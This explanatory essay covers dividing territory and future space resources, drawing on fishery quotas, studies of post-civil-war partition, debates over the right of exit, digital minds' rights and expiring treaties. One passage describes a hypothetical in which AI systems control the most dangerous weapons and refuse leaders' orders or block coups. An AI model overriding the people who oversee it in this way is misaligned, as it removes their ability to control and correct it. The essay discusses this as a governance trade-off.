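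Governments might have introduced quotas mainly where fish were already plentiful. To allow for this, Costello and colleagues matched fisheries with quotas to others with similar ecosystems or kinds of fish. Without quotas, the proportion of collapsed fisheries rose by about 0.54 percentage points a year. Depending on the matching, each year with quotas reduced the risk of collapse by 0.37 to 0.54 points, which cancelled most or all of that trend. They estimate that if every fishery had adopted quotas in 1970, only 9 per cent would have been in collapse in 2003.

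Catch size is an imperfect measure of how many fish are left, because a strict limit also makes the catch smaller. The comparison is also between fisheries with quotas and all others, whether those had a fleet-wide limit or none, so it can't separate the benefit of dividing the catch from the benefit of limiting it.

Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017) tested the effect on racing more directly in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*. They matched each of 39 American fisheries that had adopted catch shares with a similar fishery that hadn't, then compared how the length of the season changed in each pair. For example, if one season grew by 60 days after the reform and its match grew by 10 over the same period, they would credit the reform with the other 50. They found strong evidence that catch shares lengthened seasons on average.

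Not every season became longer. *Slowing the race to fish*, an essay by Birkenbach and colleagues about their study, explains that some fisheries already had rules that spread out the catch. In a few others, the season became shorter. These tended to involve cheaper fish where crews caught several species, perhaps because they caught the cheap fish quickly to leave more time for the valuable ones.

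Even when quotas slow the race to fish, someone has to decide who gets them. Governments have often given them free to boat owners based on their past catches, which leaves out hired crews and people who want to start fishing later. Sea Grant, an American marine research programme, describes the complaint that corporations end up with the quotas at the expense of small-scale fishermen. When fewer owners hold the quotas, the industry can become more efficient, but some fishing towns can lose jobs.

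The complaint is stronger when a division is permanent. Iceland gave fishing quotas to people whose boats had been fishing in the early 1980s, and in 2007 the United Nations Human Rights Committee considered a case from two fishermen who had to buy or rent theirs. The committee thought the original method might have been reasonable as a temporary measure, but it objected to giving the first owners a lasting privilege that they kept even if they stopped fishing and rented out their quotas. Someone born after a permanent division of space could make the same objection.

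Quotas also depend on a government that can count the catch, punish cheats and lower the limit when fish become scarce. They are much harder to maintain between countries. When mackerel spread into Icelandic waters in the 2000s, Iceland's catch grew from almost nothing in 2005 to more than 100,000 tonnes in 2008. Iceland and its neighbours agreed that there should be a limit, but each wanted the others to accept smaller shares. They couldn't agree on a new division, and for years their combined catches exceeded what scientists advised. The fishing evidence therefore supports the claim that secure shares remove the reason to race, but it doesn't show that rival powers could easily secure them.

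### New borders after civil wars

Division after a civil war takes place under much worse conditions, because the parties have just been killing one another. Some people argue that they should stop trying to share a country. The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann makes the best-known case for separation. He applies the logic of an arms race to ethnic groups that live in the same towns with no government to protect them. Each group may mistake the other's defences for preparations to attack, and try to drive the other out first.

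Kaufmann argues that war also hardens people's loyalties, so promises to share power aren't believable. Moving the groups into separate, defensible regions would remove the reason to strike first. But *When All Else Fails* (Kaufmann 1998) recommends separation only when massive violence is otherwise almost certain.

In *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic War*, Sambanis (2000) assembled data on all civil wars since 1944 and compared countries that had been divided with countries that had stayed whole. He found that partition didn't help prevent another war, and that it might not be necessary for ending lower levels of ethnic violence.

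Chapman and Roeder (2007), in *Partition as a Solution to Wars of Nationalism*, started with much of the same data and reached the opposite conclusion. They distinguished four outcomes that other researchers had often combined or compared more loosely:

| Outcome | Who governs the disputed region | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Partition | A new independent state | Bangladesh |
| De facto separation | The rebels, but without recognised independence | Abkhazia |
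| Autonomy | A regional government under the old state | Southern Sudan after 1972 |
| Unitary government | The old state, without a separate regional government | Most other cases |

Chapman and Roeder expected partition to work best because it leaves the two sides with fewer decisions to make together. Under autonomy, they may quarrel over taxes, police and schools, and each quarrel can become a dispute about who is in charge. After independence, they no longer have to agree on most of these, and they would have to cross an international border to start another fight.

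In a study of 72 wars, seven of which ended in partition, peace was more likely to have survived two years after the fighting where there had been a partition. This held even after the researchers allowed for the length and deadliness of the war, national income and the presence of peacekeepers. De facto separation and autonomy had no statistically clear effect on peace. Where peacekeepers were present, peace survived in 80 per cent of the partitions and 64 per cent of the countries that stayed whole, but the 80 per cent is based on only five cases.

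### Why the studies disagree

In *What's in a Line?* (2009), Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl reproduced Chapman and Roeder's result and then changed one choice in the analysis at a time. In the following table, a larger number means that partition appears to do more for peace. The numbers can be compared between rows, but they aren't percentages.

| What the analysis counts | Wars | Estimated effect of partition | Statistically significant? |
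|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman and Roeder's original choices | 72 | 2.43 | Yes |
| Only a return to full civil war as a failure | 72 | 1.35 | No |
| Only wars over self-determination | 39 | 1.65 | No |
| Croatia's partition as happening in 1991 | 72 | 1.37 | Barely |

The dispute about Croatia shows how much one case can change the success rate. Croatia declared independence from Yugoslavia in 1991 and gained international recognition soon afterwards. It then fought Serbs who wanted to secede from Croatia, and defeated them in 1995. Chapman and Roeder treat the partition as the outcome of the fighting that ended in 1995 and was followed by peace. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl date it to 1991, so in their account another war soon followed. The earlier date reduces the number of successes among the seven partitions from six to five, or from 86 to 71 per cent.

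Researchers also disagree about what counts as a partition. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl see little reason to exclude places such as Northern Cyprus, which has its own government and army but little international recognition. Their data cover 145 civil wars between 1945 and 1999, with 12 partitions under a strict definition and 22 under a looser one. Partition did not significantly reduce the risk of another war under either definition.

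Chapman and Roeder had anticipated some of these objections. When they included all civil wars and used Sambanis's original definitions for other variables, they still found that creating independent states helped. They think it is a mistake to group these states with regions whose status is still disputed, because the dispute itself gives people a reason to fight.

Neither side can run an experiment, and countries aren't partitioned at random. In Chapman and Roeder's data, partition followed especially deadly wars and never happened in a country that had been democratic. Such countries might have fared differently from others even without a new border. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl accept that their study can't establish exactly what partition causes. The evidence is too weak to support partition as a general remedy, but it doesn't show that partition never works.

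Divisions that begin peacefully may be more relevant to an early bargain over space. Chapman and Roeder also studied new states formed between 1955 and 2002 that weren't experiencing ethnic violence at independence. Ethnic violence later broke out in 20 per cent of those created by partition and 22 per cent of the others, most of which were former colonies. This suggests that peaceful partition is no riskier than other peaceful ways of founding a state, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the original countries had stayed together.

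### Moving people and guarding the line

Complete separation can require moving people by force, which may cause the suffering that separation is supposed to prevent. The New Republic's *The Other Horror* estimates that between half a million and a million people died when eastern European countries expelled their German populations after the Second World War. This shows how deadly large transfers can be, though it was not a partition after a civil war. When Britain divided India in 1947, well over ten million people fled across the new borders, and hundreds of thousands or more died.

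Kaufmann answers that separation may still be the lesser evil if the alternative is a massacre. Acting on this requires someone to predict the massacre correctly before moving anyone. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl also question whether groups must live apart to be safe. Greeks and Turks in Cyprus were still only partly separated between 1968 and 1974, but there was almost no violence between them, partly because Turkey threatened to invade. Large-scale fighting returned when officers from Greece backed a coup and Turkey did invade. Outside powers influenced peace there more than the number of mixed villages did.

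Supporters of partition have continued to refine their case. Johnson (2010), in *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic Civil War*, looks at how independence, the distribution of ethnic groups and the balance of power after a war affect whether violence returns. These conditions may explain why violence returns after some partitions and not others, but they also make partition harder to recommend, because whoever draws the border has to get several things right at once, often in the middle of a war.

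Dividing unclaimed galaxies would avoid the worst of these harms, since nobody would have to leave home. If powers waited until people with different values had settled the same places, a division could force some of them to move. Partition would therefore be much easier early on, while the space is still empty.

New borders can't end rivalry by themselves, though, because partition removes the government that both sides once shared. Eritrea became independent from Ethiopia in 1993, and the two countries fought a bloody war over their border from 1998 to 2000. Both had accepted the division but disagreed about exactly where the border should be. A study that checks for peace two years after a civil war would count this partition as a success. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl also followed countries until the end of 1999 and still found no benefit from partition. But even half a century is short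 compared with a division meant to last millions of years.

Some lasting partitions have had unusual protection. Pakistan and Bangladesh have not fought each other since 1971, but India lies between them. In Cyprus, Turkey's army is far stronger than the Greek Cypriot forces. A nightwatchman or the distance between galaxies might provide similar protection, but two powers on the same planet would have neither at first.

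Divided groups might benefit from a general rule against moving borders by force. Fearon (2004) argues in *Separatist Wars, Partition, and World Order* that the major powers have had an implicit bargain of this kind since the 1950s, and compares it to an arms control agreement. He warns that if those powers start dividing weaker countries whenever it seems convenient, every state will have more to fear. Russia broke the rule by annexing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of Ukraine in 2022. But most borders have not moved for decades, although no world government guards them.

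## What is owed to people inside a share, and to those left out?

Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978 and drove the Khmer Rouge from power within weeks. In less than four years, the regime had caused the deaths of well over a million Cambodians and raided Vietnamese villages. Perfectly secure borders would have prevented the raids but also kept the Vietnamese army out, and the killing in Cambodia might have gone on much longer.

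A partition involves a similar trade. It keeps powerful groups from attacking one another by guaranteeing each that nobody will interfere within its own share. This protects the variety of societies, but it can be terrible for people who live in the wrong one.

### A dictator with secure borders

The deal between the United States and China in *AI 2040* could have this effect. If governments received space in proportion to their populations and could do as they liked with it, China's would get about a sixth. By one of Bostrom's estimates, the reachable universe could support at least 10⁵² human lives of ordinary length, so more than 10⁵¹ people might live under whatever the Chinese leadership decided. Even if most of them had tolerable lives, that leadership would have more unaccountable power than any ruler has ever had.

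Counting people in this way also rewards a ruler for ruling people who have no say. The American constitution, for example, counted three-fifths of enslaved people towards a state's seats in Congress, which gave slaveholders more power to keep them enslaved.

Supporters of the plan can reply that it gives claims to individuals, so each Chinese citizen would own part of space herself. But a government that controlled her income, her news and her AI systems could probably get her to sign her claim away, and outsiders might not be able to tell that she had done so unwillingly.

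The deal could also make dictators harder to remove. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander describes AI systems taking control of the most dangerous weapons around 2040, while the American president and the Chinese leader continue to make day-to-day policy. If ordered to launch nuclear missiles for no reason, the AI would refuse, and it might also block a coup. That would help protect a democracy, but a coup is sometimes the only way to remove a tyrant. The Soviet Union and China both became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died, but Alexander thinks medicine will probably have conquered ageing by then, so a dictator might never die of old age.

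Refusing to deal with an autocracy could still be worse. If it had a 30 per cent chance of winning a contest for everything, a deal that gave it a sixth would put fewer people under its rule on average, even before counting the damage from the contest. This justifies letting a dictator have a share, but not leaving out protections he would have accepted for the residents. He might accept a right to leave, for example, because he may care more about staying in power than about stopping people in distant galaxies from moving away.

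### Toleration and the right to leave

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas defends a society that leaves oppressive communities alone. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he compares communities to islands in a sea of mutual toleration. Norton (2003) explains in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* that these communities can restrict speech, religion and the role of women. The society as a whole is liberal because people can found communities and move between them.

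Kukathas bases this on conscience. Forcing people to act against their deepest convictions causes them anguish and has often caused wars. He doesn't think people need to question those convictions to live a good life. His example is a Muslim fisherman in the Malaysian state of Kelantan, who has never examined his beliefs but has friends, a family, a skill he is proud of and a religion that gives his life meaning. Outsiders who insisted on challenging the fisherman's view of the world might not help him.

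In an earlier essay, Kukathas (2001) compares two imaginary societies. In the Federation of Liberty, no community may attack another or intervene in its affairs. Some communities might keep slaves. Outsiders could broadcast messages to the slaves and shelter any who escaped, but they couldn't enter by force to free people who had no way to ask for help. In the Union of Liberty, everyone has the same rights unless they choose to give them up, and a central court decides when to intervene.

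Kukathas prefers the Federation, although he calls the choice unhappy. He expects the most powerful groups to capture the Union's court and impose their own idea of liberty on everyone else. He adds that strong central institutions don't always free slaves, since the United States combined a constitution devoted to liberty with slavery.

This is the familiar worry about an enforcer strong enough to rob everyone. But the Federation's principle of non-interference protects slaveholders as firmly as fishermen. Kukathas says there is no third possibility. A narrow code like the one Forethought's nightwatchmen would enforce looks like an attempt at one, since it would create a final authority with very little to decide. Kukathas could reply that somebody still has to interpret the code.

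### When people can't use the right

Fagan writes in *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'* (2006) that Kukathas treats leaving as a member's only fundamental right, and as enough to prevent oppression. Susan Moller Okin had already criticised this idea in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), arguing that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. A girl may get less schooling than her brothers, grow up believing that obedience is her purpose, and marry young. By the time she is old enough to leave, she may have no income and several children.

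Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, make a similar point with two examples. The first is Kukathas's Fatima, who is content as a wife and mother in her village. He considers her free because nobody would stop her from leaving, even if she doesn't know she could. Baccarini and Perhat add Meliha, who hates the same kind of life but has never heard of any other. If she learned of one and tried to leave, she would probably die on the journey or arrive without the skills to support herself.

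Kukathas answers that every choice involves some loss. An employer who raises your wages makes resigning more expensive, but doesn't take away your freedom. The comparison works for Fatima, who has something good to give up, but not for Meliha, because her community has made every alternative miserable by keeping her ignorant.

Some people could leave only by giving up much of their identity. Fagan cites research by Sawitri Saharso on Hindustani women in the Netherlands whose husbands abused them. Dutch law let them divorce, but many had grown up believing that a woman's standing depended on her marriage, and their families might refuse to take them back. The legal right to leave helped them much less than it helped women who could divorce and keep their friends.

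Okin also asked why the victims should be the ones to leave. A devout Catholic woman who objects to an all-male priesthood may want a say in her church more than she wants to leave it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* points out that giving her that say encourages the state to rewrite the church's rules, which is what Kukathas wanted to avoid.

Children are the hardest case for Kukathas, who admits that his view leaves them "at the mercy of their groups". Norton, who agrees with much of his book, would require every child to have an education and every adult to have a way to make a living outside the group. If parents refused a child necessary medical care, the state could remove the child.

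The philosopher Michael Otsuka has proposed an archipelago with stronger guarantees of this kind. Even a theocracy would have to teach its children about other societies and prepare them to live elsewhere. Baccarini and Perhat like the idea but doubt that it would last, because leaders who believe in their theocracy will see that educated children may leave or change it. Someone outside the theocracy would have to make these leaders keep the schools open, and the result would be much like an ordinary liberal state.

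### How would anyone leave a star system?

The philosopher William Galston lists four conditions for a meaningful right to leave (summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and all four would be harder to meet in space.

| Condition | In a closed village | In a star system with one owner |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that other ways of life exist | A traveller or a radio may bring news | The owner may control every message from outside |
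| Being able to judge them | A few years of school can help a lot | Residents may get all their education from the owner's AI systems |
| Being independent enough to act on that judgement | Leaving may feel like a betrayal | The owner may have designed the residents' minds |
| Being fit for life elsewhere | People who leave may lack a language or a trade | Residents' bodies may survive only in conditions that exist at home |

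A resident also needs transport to leave. Getting a 1,000-tonne ship to a tenth of the speed of light takes at least 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules, roughly three-quarters of the energy humanity now uses in a year. At that speed, the trip from the Sun to the nearest star would take more than 40 years. Nobody could leave secretly or without access to the owner's power stations.

People who run as computer programs could travel as radio signals. But sending a file doesn't remove the original. If Mina transmitted herself to another star, one Mina would be free and another would still be in the owner's computer. For her to escape completely, someone would have to make sure the owner had deleted every copy, including the backups.

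She would also need somewhere to go. An owner could create a trillion loyal followers and send them next door to outvote the existing residents. If neighbours feared this, they would refuse to let anyone in. The founders of a partition could set aside a refuge in each region, under rules that no single owner controlled.

They could also let people who leave take part of the territory with them. If a galaxy had a billion residents, each might be entitled to a billionth of its resources. The owner would then have a strong reason to treat residents well, and neighbours would have less reason to turn them away. But neighbours could enlarge their shares by recruiting residents, and might spend heavily on propaganda to do it. Competition for members, which is fairly harmless when members bring no territory, would become competition for power.

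None of this helps people whose owner created them to want to stay. Fagan quotes Kukathas as saying that freedom depends on whether people can act on their preferences, not on which preferences they have. By this test, a galaxy full of servants designed to adore their master would count as free.

Baccarini and Perhat object to a milder kind of manipulation. They imagine a judge, Meghan, who convicts someone in good faith because an intelligence agency has hidden some of the evidence. They think she has acted on the agency's conscience instead of her own. A designed servant is a harder case because it never had a different conscience. If the owner did wrong, it was in creating such a mind, so a rule against it would have to apply before the mind existed.

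Ordinary believers could produce a similar result by choice. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects somebody to tell an AI assistant to keep them faithful to their religion, and others to copy them to prove their own loyalty. Another participant doubts that many settlers would stay equally dogmatic for thousands of years, and suggests forbidding people from making permanent commitments when they don't know what they are giving up. Such a ban might protect the first generation, but their children could grow up with the same AI.

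### People who weren't at the table

In Fearon's bargaining model, a group that can't fight may get nothing. That group could include most people alive at the time of a division and everyone born later.

The founders might appoint somebody to speak for later generations. Hungary's parliament did this in 2008, when it elected a commissioner for future generations with considerable powers over environmental matters. A few years later, a new government folded the office into a larger one and reduced its independence, and the future generations it represented had no vote to oppose the change.

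Reserving resources for latecomers is more substantial, but there may be very many latecomers. If ten billion founders divided 90 per cent of space and reserved the rest for ten trillion people born later, each founder would get 9,000 times as much as each latecomer. A larger reserve would be fairer, but whoever managed it would control more of the universe than any ordinary owner, and the founders would have reason to fight over the job.

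Forethought expects nearly all future beings to be digital, because digital beings can reproduce faster than humans and live in many more environments. It also expects AI companies to train their systems not to ask for rights, since the companies profit from owning them. If that happens, a lack of complaints would be very weak evidence that the systems had nothing to complain about.

Giving digital minds full political rights could leave humans with almost no power. If ten billion humans and a trillion digital people each had one vote, humans would have about 1 per cent of the votes. Denying them any rights could mean enslaving nearly everyone who ever lives. Forethought doesn't claim to know what a good arrangement would be, and warns that granting digital minds too many rights too early could make it harder to keep control of AI. This uncertainty is a good reason not to settle the question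 permanently in the first treaty.

To take absent people into account, John Rawls asked in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) what principles people would choose if they didn't know who they would be. A president who might turn out to be any resident of any galaxy would probably care less about where the border falls and much more about schools and the right to leave. But real negotiators know who they are, so the thought experiment can show what would be fair without giving them a reason to agree to it.

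### A truce or a shared principle

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls distinguishes two kinds of peace between people who disagree deeply. The first is a modus vivendi, an arrangement that each side keeps only because it expects to lose by breaking it. His example is Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so each would have stopped tolerating the other as soon as it became strong enough.

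After decades of civil war in France, the Edict of Nantes in 1598 let Protestants worship in many places and keep garrisons in fortified towns. Royal armies had broken their military power by 1629, and in 1685 Louis XIV revoked the edict. He also forbade ordinary Protestants to leave the country and made galley slaves of men caught trying. About 200,000 people got out anyway. The balance of power had protected Protestants' worship and their freedom to leave, and they lost both after it changed.

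Rawls calls the second kind of peace an overlapping consensus. People with different religions or philosophies support the same basic rules, each for their own moral reasons. A Catholic might defend religious freedom because she believes God wants sincere faith, and an atheist might defend it because he believes people should run their own lives. Neither would abandon the rules just because their side had grown. In 1965 the Catholic Church officially accepted a right to religious freedom and based it on human dignity, even though many countries still had large Catholic majorities.

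A truce can turn into a consensus. Rawls thought people might first accept toleration reluctantly and then come to value it, and Norton attributes a similar view to Kukathas. But this change took centuries in Europe, where people of different faiths traded, argued and sometimes married. Owners of distant galaxies might never have that contact.

A reliable enforcer could make a truce last even if the owners' motives never changed, because no owner could exploit a shift in power. But it could enforce only what the owners had agreed to. Self-interest gives each owner a reason to insist on safe borders, but not on good treatment for a neighbour's residents. Protections for those residents will therefore depend on at least some founders demanding them for moral reasons.

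### What a minimum code could protect

The founders could agree to ban the worst treatment everywhere. A common objection is that any such ban imposes one culture's values on the rest. Baccarini and Perhat answer by citing Brian Barry, who observed that people in every period have used much the same methods to hurt one another, including pain, imprisonment and hunger.

Barry discusses the Hindu goddess Sittala Devi, whom people worshipped for protection against smallpox. After vaccination eliminated the disease in India, some critics regretted the loss of her cult and thought it typically Western to assume that health is always better than sickness. But her worshippers had prayed to her because they didn't want smallpox.

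This is a good argument for a code that protects humans. It may not cover an artificial mind that is untroubled by confinement but suffers when it has to leave a task unfinished. A list drawn up before such minds exist would probably miss some of the worst things that could happen to them.

A ban on torture and slavery also wouldn't help Meliha, whose community can keep her there without violence. Protecting her would mean checking what children learn and whether adults can contact outsiders. That would require much closer surveillance than looking for weapons, and a sincere religious community could reasonably see it as an attack on its way of life.

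There are options besides sending in an army and relying on people to leave. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (Zucker 2022) argues that theorists have framed the choice too narrowly because they overlook how the state itself helps make members of minority groups vulnerable. The enforcer of a partition would similarly help make residents vulnerable, because it would recognise an owner's title and guard the border. It could make that protection conditional, for instance by refusing to enforce an owner's contracts while residents couldn't leave. Cancelling the owner's title altogether would be more dangerous, because if neighbours could then claim the territory, they would have a reason to invent accusations.

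### Agreements that expire

If the founders can't tell which rights will matter in a thousand years, they could make the agreement temporary. William MacAskill of Forethought proposes that major new laws and institutions expire after a set period unless people renew them. He thinks this is especially important for the rights of AI systems and the use of space. The period could be 20 years, or it could depend on how much computation has taken place, since digital people might experience centuries in 20 years.

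Thomas Jefferson made a similar proposal to James Madison in 1789. He argued that the earth belongs to the living, and used mortality tables to calculate that most of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years. He concluded that every law should expire after that time. Madison replied that if property rights expired, people who wanted to restore them would fight violently with people who wanted to change them.

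Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a temporary agreement that worked. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. The Americans were far ahead in the technology and began with about 60 per cent of the votes, though important decisions also needed some support from allies. The other members accepted these terms partly because the agreement was interim and they expected to get a better deal later, when the American lead had shrunk.

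Negotiations for a permanent agreement began in 1969. The agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share of the votes at 40 per cent and took the management of the system away from an American company. The United States had tried to keep the interim terms for as long as possible. Those terms stayed in force until the members agreed on new ones, so delay helped the United States, which already had the advantage. If the interim terms had expired on a fixed date, delay would have helped whichever country expected to do best without an agreement.

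Intelsat's members could redistribute votes without moving anyone, but taking back a galaxy after people have lived there for a thousand years would be much harder. The American lead in satellites was also likely to shrink, whereas a country that leads in AI might be even further ahead by the time shares are renegotiated, so a weak country might prefer a small permanent share to a larger temporary one.

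The right to revise a division also gives the holders something to compete for. Suppose two holders share resources that yield 100 in each period between renewals, and strength decides how they divide the part open to revision. In the contest model, each keeps only 25 per period after competing if everything is open, but 47.5 if only a tenth is. If nothing is open, each keeps 50, but no one can correct a mistake. Regularly reopening a small part might be worth the loss of 2.5 each, particularly if that part went to people the first agreement had left out.

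The founders could also keep the borders permanent and reopen only the rules about how owners treat people. This would remove the chance to win territory, though owners would still compete to control the vote. A theocracy, for example, would have good reason to fight a rule about schools if it expected educated children to leave.

A concession to oppressors can have an end date too. The American constitution stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and Congress imposed a ban on the first day it could. But traders who knew the deadline was coming shipped about 40,000 captive Africans into South Carolina between 1804 and 1807. The constitution set no end date for slavery itself, and the number of enslaved people grew from about 1.2 million in 1810 to almost 4 million in 1860.
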